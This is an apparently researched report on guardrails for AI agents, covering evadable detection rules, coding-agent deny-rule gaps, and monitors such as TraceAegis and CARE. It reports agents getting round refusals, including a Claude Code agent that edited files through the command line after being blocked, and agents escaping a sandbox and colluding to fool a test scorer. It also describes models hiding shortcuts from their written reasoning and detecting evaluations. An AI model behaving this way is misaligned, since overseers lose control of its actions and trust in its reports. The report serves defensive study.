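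The usual tests would not reveal a mismatch, because they run the pattern on text and never run the shell. They also would not reveal that a rule misses variants of an attack. Of the 292 Sigma rules, a simple test could have exposed the 12 that were broken, but the 129 evadable rules would have passed because they do detect the attack in the form their writers had in mind. Similarly, ATR's rules passed their own tests and still missed every paraphrase.

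## Do agents get round rules when nobody is attacking?

The researchers who rewrote commands for the Sigma study were trying to evade the rules. An agent that books meetings or fixes code is not trying to evade rules, but it still has a task to finish when a rule blocks one way of doing it.

### What an agent does with a refusal

Suppose the office changes its password rule from "ask" to "refuse". A worker then asks the agent to invite visitors to a workshop and make sure they can get on the wifi. The agent proposes an invitation with the wifi password in the notes, and the software refuses it. The agent still has the worker's request to fulfil. As in the runtime that Jin and colleagues built, the model reads the refusal and proposes something else. It would do the same after an error such as a mistyped address, and often only the wording of the message distinguishes a refusal from an error.

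The agent might now send the invitation without the password and suggest that visitors ask for it at reception. This alternative is harmless, and the rule has worked. Or the agent might move the password to the title, which the rule does not check. It would then have knowingly disregarded a restriction, where "knowingly" means only that the model had read the refusal before it acted.

In incidental evasion, as in the "passphrase" invitation, the agent has not yet been refused. An agent that wrote "wifi code" in its first proposal would not be trying to evade anything. Using the same words in a second proposal, after a refusal, would be harder to excuse. A person who reads the log can distinguish these cases, but a rule that checks each call separately treats them the same.

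The content of the refusal matters too. An agent told only which word triggered the rule may replace that word, which is a sensible response to the message but defeats the purpose of the rule. An agent that looks for another route will often find one, since most of the published denylists that Chen and Lin examined left some way to perform the operation they were meant to block.

### Two coding agents

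Markus Eisele came across an incidental gap in October 2026. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, Eisele describes asking a coding agent to change one small part of a web application, adjust its test and leave the rest of the project alone. A small program was meant to check the location of each edit beforehand. The agent made both changes and the test passed, but neither edit went through the check because Eisele had attached it to one editing tool and the agent used another.

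The policy allowed both edits, but the check would have missed a forbidden edit made with the same tool. Eisele found the gap only by reading the tool calls, because the finished work looked correct. The repair extended the check to four editing tools, but at first the check blocked an edit that the policy allowed, because it could not find the tool's arguments where the documentation placed them.

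*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a less innocent case from November 2026. A project to build training in secure software development kept its code in one repository (a project's store of files) and its teaching material in another. Both repositories had a folder with the same name. Bell Main's team had written a deny rule to stop Claude Code from editing this folder in the code repository, but the rule gave the folder's location relative to wherever the session was working. When the session moved to the other repository, the rule began to block the edits Bell Main wanted to the teaching material and stopped protecting the folder in the code repository.

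When the software refused an edit, the agent reported the refusal and said it would make the same change through the command line. Bell Main told it that the permissions were fixed and that it should carry on. When the software later refused again, the agent stopped, reported that it had worked around the rule more than once in the session, and said it should have asked first.

The rule pointed at the wrong folder and did not cover every way of changing a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, such rules apply to the built-in file tools and to file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens files itself. Bell Main concludes that agents follow a rule's literal text, and that this text banned the editing tool in that folder but did not ban changes to the files.

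That reading is generous, because the agent had described its second route as a way to make the change that the software had just refused. It knowingly disregarded the refusal, though this was a mild case, since it disclosed the workaround and its user told it to continue. The result was harmless because the rule was wrong. But the agent found the rule's fault only afterwards, so it might well have done the same if the rule had been right.

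Bell Main had also misread the refusal at first, thinking a safety filter was reacting to the deliberately insecure examples in the teaching material, and had told the agent to loosen the rule. This mistake is easy to make when a refusal comes without an explanation.

A second AI agent then reviewed the project's settings and found more problems. The rule meant to keep the first agent from reading a file of secrets had the same fault and had stopped working in the same way. Nothing prevented the first agent from editing the settings file or the scripts that checked its actions, though it had not done so.

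A one-character change seemed enough to fix the original rule. Bell Main postponed the fix until somebody could test it in a fresh session by trying to modify the protected folder through both the editing tool and the command line.

### Measured rates

Published cases cannot show how common this behaviour is, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of these had elements of both overreach and deception. Bell Main's agent overreached but reported it.

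In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an offline environment that limits what a program can reach, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

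Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come closest to measuring how often agents get round rules when nobody is attacking. In Codex, a language-model judge can review commands that would run outside the sandbox. When it refuses one, it returns its verdict with an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. Each run of the first test begins just after such a refusal. The agent passes if it ends the task or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a flaw in the judge's setup. The second test begins after a barrier in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error, and the agent fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier ruled out.

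Anthropic tested whether a model would leave a sandbox that the testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports fewer escapes. Both articles rely on Anthropic's own tests.

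The security company Gray Swan tests 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

| Test | What counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a reviewer (OpenAI) | Retrying a similar command or exploiting a flaw in the reviewer's set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol 5%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
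| Barrier in the environment (OpenAI) | Looking for a way round the barrier | GPT-5.6 Sol 64%, GPT-6 Astra 19% |
| Weakened sandbox (Help Net Security) | Using credentials or files from outside | Mythos 5 39%, Opus 5.5 3.3%, Mythos 5.2 3.1% |
| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan, Faisal) | Any form of cheating, as a share of runs | From 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Neither the sandbox test nor Gray Swan's directly measures how often agents evade pattern rules. The weakened sandbox limited where an agent could go, not how it worded its commands. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. It didn't need to disguise the deletion, because deleting files was part of its task. A model could therefore do badly on these tests without evading a pattern rule, or do well and still evade one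 by accident.

OpenAI's reviewer test does start from a refusal, but the refusal comes from a language model rather than a pattern rule. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were repeats of similar commands, and it exploited a flaw in the reviewer's set-up in only 0.3% of runs. A simple retry could do more damage against a pattern rule, which may not match the second command, than against a reviewer that correctly interprets the command and can refuse it again.

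### Why the rates differ so much

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the model. On Gray Swan's test, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Newer models have often cheated less than their predecessors. For example, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but noise cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

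Mythos 5.2 left the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. The two figures count different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence, but the model's rate was low in both tests.

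The form of the refusal probably matters as well. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round 5% of the reviewer's refusals but 64% of the barriers in the environment. The reviewer's message included an instruction not to try similar actions, whereas an "access denied" error may look like an ordinary obstacle. OpenAI did not run the same tasks with both kinds of message, so other differences between the tests could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also notes that most of the barriers protected nothing very important.

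Other results from OpenAI are consistent with this. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. With a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Such instructions take little effort to add, and a rule's author can do something similar by stating in the refusal what the rule protects and whom the agent should ask. Codex rules already have a field for such a justification.

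OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to agents' eagerness to finish the task and their assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. A denylist also allows anything it doesn't prohibit, so neither the agent nor the rule set will stop an action that nobody thought to list.

A refusal may also affect other agents that can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents had a shared record of their teammates' work. Nearly all agents copied a cheat from the record when it was labelled as accepted. Fewer copied one labelled as rejected, but most still did, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents were cheating to pass automated checks on their work, not evading a deny rule. Still, a team that lets its agents read each other's logs may want to remove workarounds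 from them.

### When training penalises the text

Bell Main could follow the agent's detour because the agent described it. Training can make agents less likely to do so. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces as it works out what to do. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

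Training shifts a model towards whatever scores better. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and the score does not show which it did. The penalty had the same weakness as a signature-style rule, because it applied to what the model wrote rather than what it did. The evidence comes from one accidental run, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

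When a deny rule blocks an agent in a finished product, the refusal becomes part of what the model reads for the rest of the session, but it does not change the model itself. The agent may find a gap in the rule by trial and error within one task, but unless it keeps notes, it starts the next session no better at avoiding the rule than before.

This protection would disappear if developers trained the model with the rule in place. If training rewarded finished tasks and a blocked call only wasted time, commands that the rule misses would earn more reward on average. The model could then learn to use them more often without reasoning about the rule. Developers might accidentally do the same by training a model on successful sessions from a product that uses the rule. The resulting evasions would look incidental in the logs.

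### From tests to ordinary use

A good result on one test may not carry over to another. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the company's reviewer. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests the model carried out attacks outside the limits of its task more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. OpenAI warns that finding no attempts in its own tests does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

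Models may also detect that they are being tested. In another AISI study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

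A model that considers the possibility may not act on it, and the effect could go either way. If a model suspects a safety test, it may behave better than usual, which would make 3.1% too low for ordinary use. But a model that takes a weakened sandbox for a puzzle may treat escaping as part of the exercise, and the figure would then be too high.

Rates of unwanted actions look much lower in monitoring than in tests. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and the model took them to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. But a completion is a single stretch of model output, and a long task may need hundreds. If tasks take 200 completions each, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of them.

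To approximate ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a new model writing the final turn. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags of at least this severity. GPT-6 Astra received 34, or about one per 1,600 tasks. The replays were fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the original session from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, near the 50% expected from guessing.

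But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore reflect what Astra left out of its reasoning, as in Google's training run, rather than better behaviour.

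## Can rules be updated fast enough, and what do broader rules cost?

A rule protects nobody until somebody has noticed an attack, written a pattern for it and delivered the pattern to the people who need it. Suppose attackers use one form of an attack for *L* days, and the rule for it arrives *D* days after the first use. The rule covers only the last *L* − *D* days, so its share of the form's life is

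max(0, 1 − *D*/*L*)

In the Michigan study of 2007, McAfee's signatures took an average of 48 days to arrive. With that delay, a rule covers the last 12 days, or 20%, of a form that attackers use for 60 days, and none of a form that they use for a week. If the rule arrives after an hour and attackers use the form for a day, it covers about 96% of that day.

The formula gives every day equal weight. Attackers who expect a rule may launch most of their attacks before it takes effect, in which case the rule stops a smaller share of attacks than the share of days it covers.

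If attackers use each form only once, *L* is close to zero, and a rule for that form is useless whether it arrives a minute later or 48 days later.

But *L* depends on the pattern as well as on the attacker. Suppose an adversary plants instructions on a hundred web pages, each worded differently but all telling the office agent to send the October figures to the same outside address. A rule that matches one wording covers one page, while a rule that matches the address covers all hundred until the adversary changes it. Defenders can therefore improve coverage by delivering rules sooner or by matching something that lasts longer. A pattern broad enough to match many wordings also lasts longer, but it usually raises more false alarms.

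Delay matters less for incidental evasion, because an agent doing ordinary work doesn't change its behavior in response to a new rule. If a model stays in use for 120 days and its operators take 12 days to find and close a gap, the new rule covers 90% of that time. The next model may write its commands differently, in which case the operators have to look for new gaps.

### Rules written by language models

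*RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language description of an attack into a rule for Splunk, a widely used tool for searching security logs. A language model first breaks the job into steps, such as choosing the logs, filtering the records and counting events. It writes each step in a simple notation with 15 keywords, so it can work out the logic before dealing with Splunk's complicated syntax. The system then assembles the rule, checks its logic and syntax, runs it in Splunk and revises it if the results look wrong.

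The first test compared the generated rules with about 1,600 official Splunk rules. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100, RulePilot with GPT-4o scored 59, compared with 39 for GPT-4o alone. This is weak evidence because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, two rules can look alike but match different events.

In a second, more direct test, they simulated 61 attacks on a Windows computer, collected about 230,000 log records and ran the generated rules on them. The table shows some of the results, grouped by the attacker's aim.

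| Attacker's aim | RulePilot recall | GPT-4o recall | RulePilot precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Run malicious code | 75% | 42% | 100% |
| Steal credentials | 45% | 26% | 100% |
| Explore the system | 44% | 10% | 67% |
| Gain higher privileges | 21% | 0% | 60% |
| Disrupt or destroy | 65% | 73% | 72% |

The percentage for each aim is rough because it is based on about five simulated attacks. RulePilot did worst when the description left out the behaviour that would give the attack away. That is a serious weakness for fast updates, since early descriptions of a new attack are often incomplete. RulePilot could consult live logs while revising a rule. If those logs contained the simulated attacks, the scores are probably too high for attacks that have not yet left any records. Nobody tested whether the rules still caught reworded versions of the attacks.

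Generating a rule with GPT-4o took 78 seconds and cost six cents. Wang and colleagues say a person must still check each rule, and one of their own examples shows why. The rule is meant to detect someone creating a login profile in a cloud account and then signing in within five minutes. Their experts preferred it to GPT-4o's version, which did not link the two events. As printed, however, the rule keeps only records that are both a profile creation and a sign-in. No record can be both, so the rule would probably never trigger.

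*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on a longer task, which included finding the relevant report on an attack and exploring the logs before writing the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.64 out of 1. The models averaged 0.59 on attacks on Linux computers but only 0.28 on cloud attacks, which took several steps and left traces in several logs. The newest models in the test are now several generations old, so current ones may do much better. The logs also covered only one to three days, too short to show how many false alarms a rule would raise over months in a large company.

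Agent Threat Rules (ATR) has an automated process meant for attacks on agents. According to its home page, a language model analyses a newly observed attack and drafts a rule, the community reviews the rule and tests its precision, and the approved rule goes to every product that uses the collection. The page gives the response time as under an hour in a comparison, but as "hours" further down.

The documentation on Socket gives timings for one update. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published two security flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Early on 11 May, a Microsoft coding agent submitted tests to the company's agent-governance toolkit, written on the assumption that ATR could detect attacks exploiting these flaws. ATR released two new rules a little over two hours later. The rules matched two of the four test examples.

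Two hours is fast, but the project counted from when the tests arrived, four days after Microsoft had published the flaws. Microsoft's toolkit updates its copy of the rules weekly, so a user who relied on that update might have waited another week. If attackers had started on the day of publication and used the same form of attack for two weeks, rules that matched it would have covered 71% of that period after a four-day delay and 21% after an eleven-day delay.

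Writing a pattern is therefore a small part of the delay. People also have to notice the attack first and check the rule afterwards. ATR's documentation also describes a slower route, in which a bot turns a contributor's report into a draft, which waits until somebody writes the pattern.

Writing rules faster also doesn't help much if each new rule covers little, and ATR's recall on PINT barely rose while its rule collection quadrupled. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a test that could show whether automated rules are broader. The evaluators remove one human-written rule from an agent's reference material, give the agent a malicious email that the rule had caught, and ask for a replacement. They can then compare the two rules on a large set of labelled emails. A similar test for ATR would compare its automated rules with its human-written ones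 on attacks that weren't used to write either set.

### Open rules and secret rules

Anyone can read ATR's rules, while many security companies keep theirs secret. Adam Lin, ATR's maintainer, argues in a proposal on the funding site Manifund that only an open standard can spread safety improvements to everyone. Few organisations have the resources to track, on their own, new attacks on agents. If they share a collection of rules, one company's discovery can protect the others, and a correction reaches all of them.

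Openness also lets outsiders check the rules. Uetz and colleagues could count the gaps in Sigma because they could read its rules, while a buyer of secret rules usually has to rely on the vendor's figures. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) asks users to report evasions and false alarms, and its documentation lists 64 evasion techniques for testing the rules. The project warns on its *Research* page that its rules check each event separately, so they cannot detect an attack that builds up gradually over many messages.

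All of this is useful to an attacker too. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a secret key, but a pattern has no key. An attacker with a published copy of the rules can test against it privately and leave no trace. If the rules are secret, the attacker has to experiment on the live system, where each failure leaves a record and may raise an alert, though this helps the defender only if someone reads the log.

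The best compromise is probably to publish general rules and keep local ones private. A rule that lists an office's suppliers or makes an exception for its payroll program is of little use to anyone else, so the community loses almost nothing if it stays private. Exceptions especially should be hidden, because an attacker who knows about one may be able to imitate the activity it permits. ATR's format already supports this by numbering private rules separately.

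### A thousand false alarms a day

Defenders who cannot write patterns fast enough can write broader ones, but when attacks are rare, most of the alerts from a broad pattern can be false. *Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) applies to intrusion detection a lesson from medical testing, where people often forget to account for how rare a disease is. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The office's password rule lost precision for the same reason when disclosures became rarer.

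For a rule, let *p* be the share of tool calls that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and ten of them are harmful. A rule set with 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 7 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Precision is 0.7%, although the rules classify 99.9% of calls correctly. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alert, reviewing them takes more than eight hours a day. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about seven in a million.

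Axelsson considered a system with a million log records a day and two daily intrusions of ten records each. Even if a detector caught every harmful record and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, only two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, so the false-positive rate mattered much more than recall. Axelsson expected operators to stop trusting a system well before its precision fell to the levels in the tool-call example.

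A single developer would have fewer alerts to review. If the developer's agent made 1,000 calls a day, the same rates would produce about one false alarm a day and one true alert about every 143 days. By the time a true alert came, the developer would have approved more than 140 harmless flagged calls in a row, and might well approve the harmful one without reading it.

### Widening a pattern

Suppose the company widens its patterns to catch more variants. The rates below are invented, for the same million calls and ten harmful ones:

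| Patterns | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 0.001% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Wider | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Very wide | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The last step catches two more harmful calls but raises 9,000 more false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold in AMIDES produced a similarly steep trade-off.

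Narrow patterns may be good enough if an attack takes several calls. If the rules catch 40% of harmful calls and an attack includes ten of them, the chance of at least one alert is over 99%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which they often aren't.

Some ways of widening a pattern produce many more unnecessary alerts than others. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined 182 rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic, at a company that monitors other organisations' networks. The rules were divided into six groups by the kind of attack they covered. In three groups, rules that matched a more general feature produced significantly more unnecessary alerts. Each general rule produced 1.27 more a day for network scans, 0.82 more for attacks on Log4j, which is widely used software, and 1.87 more in the third group. The general rules in that third group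 also relied on indirect signs of an attack, so the study could not separate the two effects.

Letting a feature appear in more places made no significant difference in any testable group, though some groups were small, so this doesn't rule out harm. For the office's password rule, the result suggests that checking the invitation's title as well as its notes may do little harm, while adding many more words to the pattern may do more.

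Better rules can also reduce alerts without missing more attacks. An analyst at the company rewrote some of its noisiest rules. The analyst made some rules require evidence that an attack had succeeded, limited repeated alerts, and added exceptions for harmless software. Over 27 days, the new rules raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals. On a standard collection of recorded attacks, they still detected every kind of successful attack that the originals had.

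These improvements may not carry over to rules that block tool calls. A blocking rule has to act before a payment goes through, so it cannot depend on whether the payment succeeded. Limiting repeated alerts saves an analyst's time, but blocking only the first of several harmful calls lets the rest through. Exceptions do work for blocking rules, but an attacker may find them and imitate the behavior they allow.

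### What a flagged skill proves

ATR's home page reports a scan of about 53,400 agent skills that flagged 11.1% of them, or roughly 5,900. The page lists these as "threats found". But the share of skills that a scanner flags is

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is now the share of skills that are malicious. Knowing that this adds up to 11.1% does not determine any of the three quantities. If every flag is correct, at least 5,900 skills are malicious. If 1% of the skills are malicious and the rules catch 80% of those, only about 430 of the flagged skills are malicious and the other 5,500 are false alarms.

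Another count from the same project suggests that false alarms were common. The abstract of Lin's scan report describes a scan of 53,577 skills from the same two sources, in which 108 rules flagged 946 skills (1.77%). ATR's home page listed 100 rules, so the rules had probably changed between the scans, and the skills are unlikely to have become six times safer. The abstract also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but confirming that would require checking all 946 flagged skills.

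For a later scan, OWASP's *Threat Intelligence*, a page from a software security non-profit, reports 1,434 flagged files out of 101,280 items and a manual analysis that confirmed 751 skills as malicious. *The Collapse of Trust* (2026), a paper on ATR, attributes the 751 to three coordinated groups, but OWASP counts only 552 flagged files from three coordinated accounts. If the groups used no other accounts, about 200 of the confirmed skills were not among the flagged files, and ATR's precision was lower than the 58% minimum that the project reports.

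Other scanners have the same problem. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by exactly one, and only 33 by all five.

They then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged as serious and had a language model compare each skill with the software project it belonged to. A skill that handles passwords looks suspicious on its own but normal inside a password manager. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless.

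This suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the alerts in the sample were false. The model read only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can surround a malicious skill with harmless-looking code. The sample also left out ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, because its skills have no surrounding project to compare. About 94% of the skills in ATR's 53,400-skill scan came from OpenClaw, so the 0.52% may be weak evidence about them.

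Checking flagged skills by hand is slow. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, but the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. A skill that isn't flagged may still be malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub after the marketplace had started scanning its skills and blocking those it flagged.

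### Old rules and their upkeep

Old rules can matter more than new ones, though new ones get most of the attention. The company that Teuwen and Zambon studied used about 290,000 rules. Over 390 days at two of its customers, the rules raised about 30 million alerts and helped detect 42 incidents. Excluding rules used only for background information, just 791 triggered.

Four of the 42 incidents, about a tenth, triggered only rules that were at most a week old, so the company would have missed them without fast updates. Ten more, almost a quarter, triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, including one that had not been updated for more than nine. The company would have missed those without its old rules. These numbers come from only two organisations, and the larger one mostly monitored requests to look up website addresses. The company believes it missed no incidents,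 but it bases this on what its customers told it, and they could not have reported intrusions they didn't notice.

A pattern can outlast the attack it was written for. One rule, last updated in 2014, was written to detect Zeus, a family of malware that generated website addresses automatically. It matched the general structure of those addresses instead of listing them. The rule later caught different malware that generated addresses in a similar way, and it raised hardly any false alarms, partly because it raised an alert only after several suspicious requests. In the coverage formula, that address structure is a feature with a very long *L*.

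Few rules are maintained this well. Vermeer, van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, found that most rules never have their pattern changed, only their labels and other accompanying information. *Alert Alchemy*, based on interviews with 17 professionals, found that security teams commonly switch off noisy rules and seldom have a routine way to report false alarms. As a result, a rule's author may never learn what was wrong, and other users keep getting the same false alarms.

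Rules for agents can also stop working when the software around them changes. The check that Eisele attached to one editing tool missed edits made with another, and Bell Main's rule protected the wrong folder once the session moved. Neither failure required a new attack, so supplying attack patterns faster would not have prevented them. Somebody has to retest the rules whenever the tools or the working environment change.

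According to its documentation, ATR depends on a single maintainer, although Microsoft and Cisco both use its rules. The project plans to add a second maintainer when sponsorship reaches $8,000 a month.

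## Do behavioural monitors and language-model judges do better?

Suppose the office agent proposes to delete Thursday's budget review from the calendar. The call is right if the worker wrote "Priya is off sick, please cancel Thursday's review", but the identical call is wrong if the worker wrote "What have I got on Thursday?" No pattern matched against the call can tell these cases apart, however often someone updates it, because the difference is in what the worker asked for.

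A behavioural monitor compares a sequence of actions with a baseline, a record or model of what the agent normally does. If the agent normally answers questions about the diary by reading it, a deletion at that point stands out. A language-model judge reads the call together with the task, so it can check whether the worker asked for the deletion.

### Learning what an agent normally does

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a monitor that learns from tool calls recorded at a gateway between an agent and its tools. It needs neither the agent's prompts nor its reasoning. One of their test agents takes a patient's symptoms, picks a hospital department and fetches a checklist for the visit. TraceAegis learns a baseline for it in three steps:

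1. It compares many normal sessions to work out which tools come before which, and which can run in either order. A patient with a sore ankle and low mood may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and it doesn't matter which checklist the agent fetches first.
2. It cuts each session into short sequences that do one job each, such as looking up the symptoms, choosing a department and fetching its checklist.
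3. A language model writes down the conditions under which each sequence occurred and merges similar ones. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either.

TraceAegis first checks whether each short sequence in a new session has occurred before. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. A session that sends somebody with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

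The researchers tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests, with 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half of these sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had a recall of 96% for the hospital agent and 93% for the purchasing agent. Without the learned baseline, the same model's recall was 78% and 76%. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but only 130 of the 150 familiar ones.

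The TraceAegis paper gives precision instead of a false-positive rate, but its figures imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 of about 300 normal sessions for the hospital agent (3%) and 21 of about 300 for the purchasing agent (7%). At these rates, false alarms would far outnumber real alerts at any organisation where attacks are rare.

A technology company also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for flaws in software. The company's internal attack team disrupted the agent's sequence of steps in 140 cases, for example by making it write its report before it had checked its findings, and TraceAegis detected 132. There is no false-alarm figure for this test. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so they are about the easiest agents to learn a baseline for.

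### CARE: rules first, then a model

Asking a model about every command is slow, and many commands are easy to decide without one. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage checker for shell commands that consults a model only when its rules don't settle the case.

CARE's first stage puts the command into a standard form. It removes wrappers, tidies up quotation marks and decodes simple encodings, within set limits and without running anything. It also keeps the original text, so later rules can match either version. This narrows but doesn't close the gap between how the checker and the shell interpret a command.

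The second stage parses the command and scores it between 0 and 1 from four views:

- **Meaning (*m*):** what kind of action it is, from harmless reading to destruction.
- **Location (*l*):** which files it touches. Reading an ordinary system file scores low and changing it scores high, while any access to a file of secrets scores high.
- **Patterns (*p*):** whether it matches any of 139 rules, most of them based on two public catalogues of attack techniques.
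- **Structure (*s*):** whether it is built in a suspicious way, such as with unusual nesting.

CARE then adds these up:

score = 0.3*m* + 0.3*l* + 0.3*p* + 0.1*s*

It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. A command with a meaning score of 0.6 and zero on every other score gets 0.18, which falls between the two thresholds.

The third stage handles this middle band. The maximum score of 1 for meaning, location or patterns adds only 0.3 to the total, so the total can't reach the denial threshold unless at least two views contribute. CARE therefore denies some commands in the band outright, such as one that changes a protected file. It sends the rest, with the evidence, to a language model instructed to deny if uncertain.

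The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. The dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of attacks, and the safe ones from a collection of everyday commands. The team kept closely related commands together when dividing the data, so that CARE wasn't tuned on near-copies of the test commands.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
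| Language-model judge alone | 67.3% | 11.2% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its judge | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

CARE did far better than the short list of patterns, almost entirely because of its rules. Only 23 of the 549 commands went to the judge. Its one net effect on the results was to release three harmless commands that copied files between computers, too few to rule out chance. Commands sent to the judge also wait longer, since the slowest 1% of checks took about 50 milliseconds or more.

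The rules-only version is still a fixed rule set, but it does well because it scores what a command does and where. Removing the meaning score cuts its recall from 76% to 42%, removing the location score cuts it to 53%, and removing the pattern rules cuts it to 61%. This is good evidence for writing better rules but rather weak evidence for adding a judge.

CARE rarely interfered with ordinary work. An agent given up to five turns on each of 300 tasks completed 65.3% of them both with and without CARE, which refused four commands in total. But CARE's false-positive rate rose to between 8% and 13% on three further test sets, whose safe commands included some chosen because they looked dangerous. On a set of published exploits, the 22 regular expressions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82, compared with 66 for CARE.

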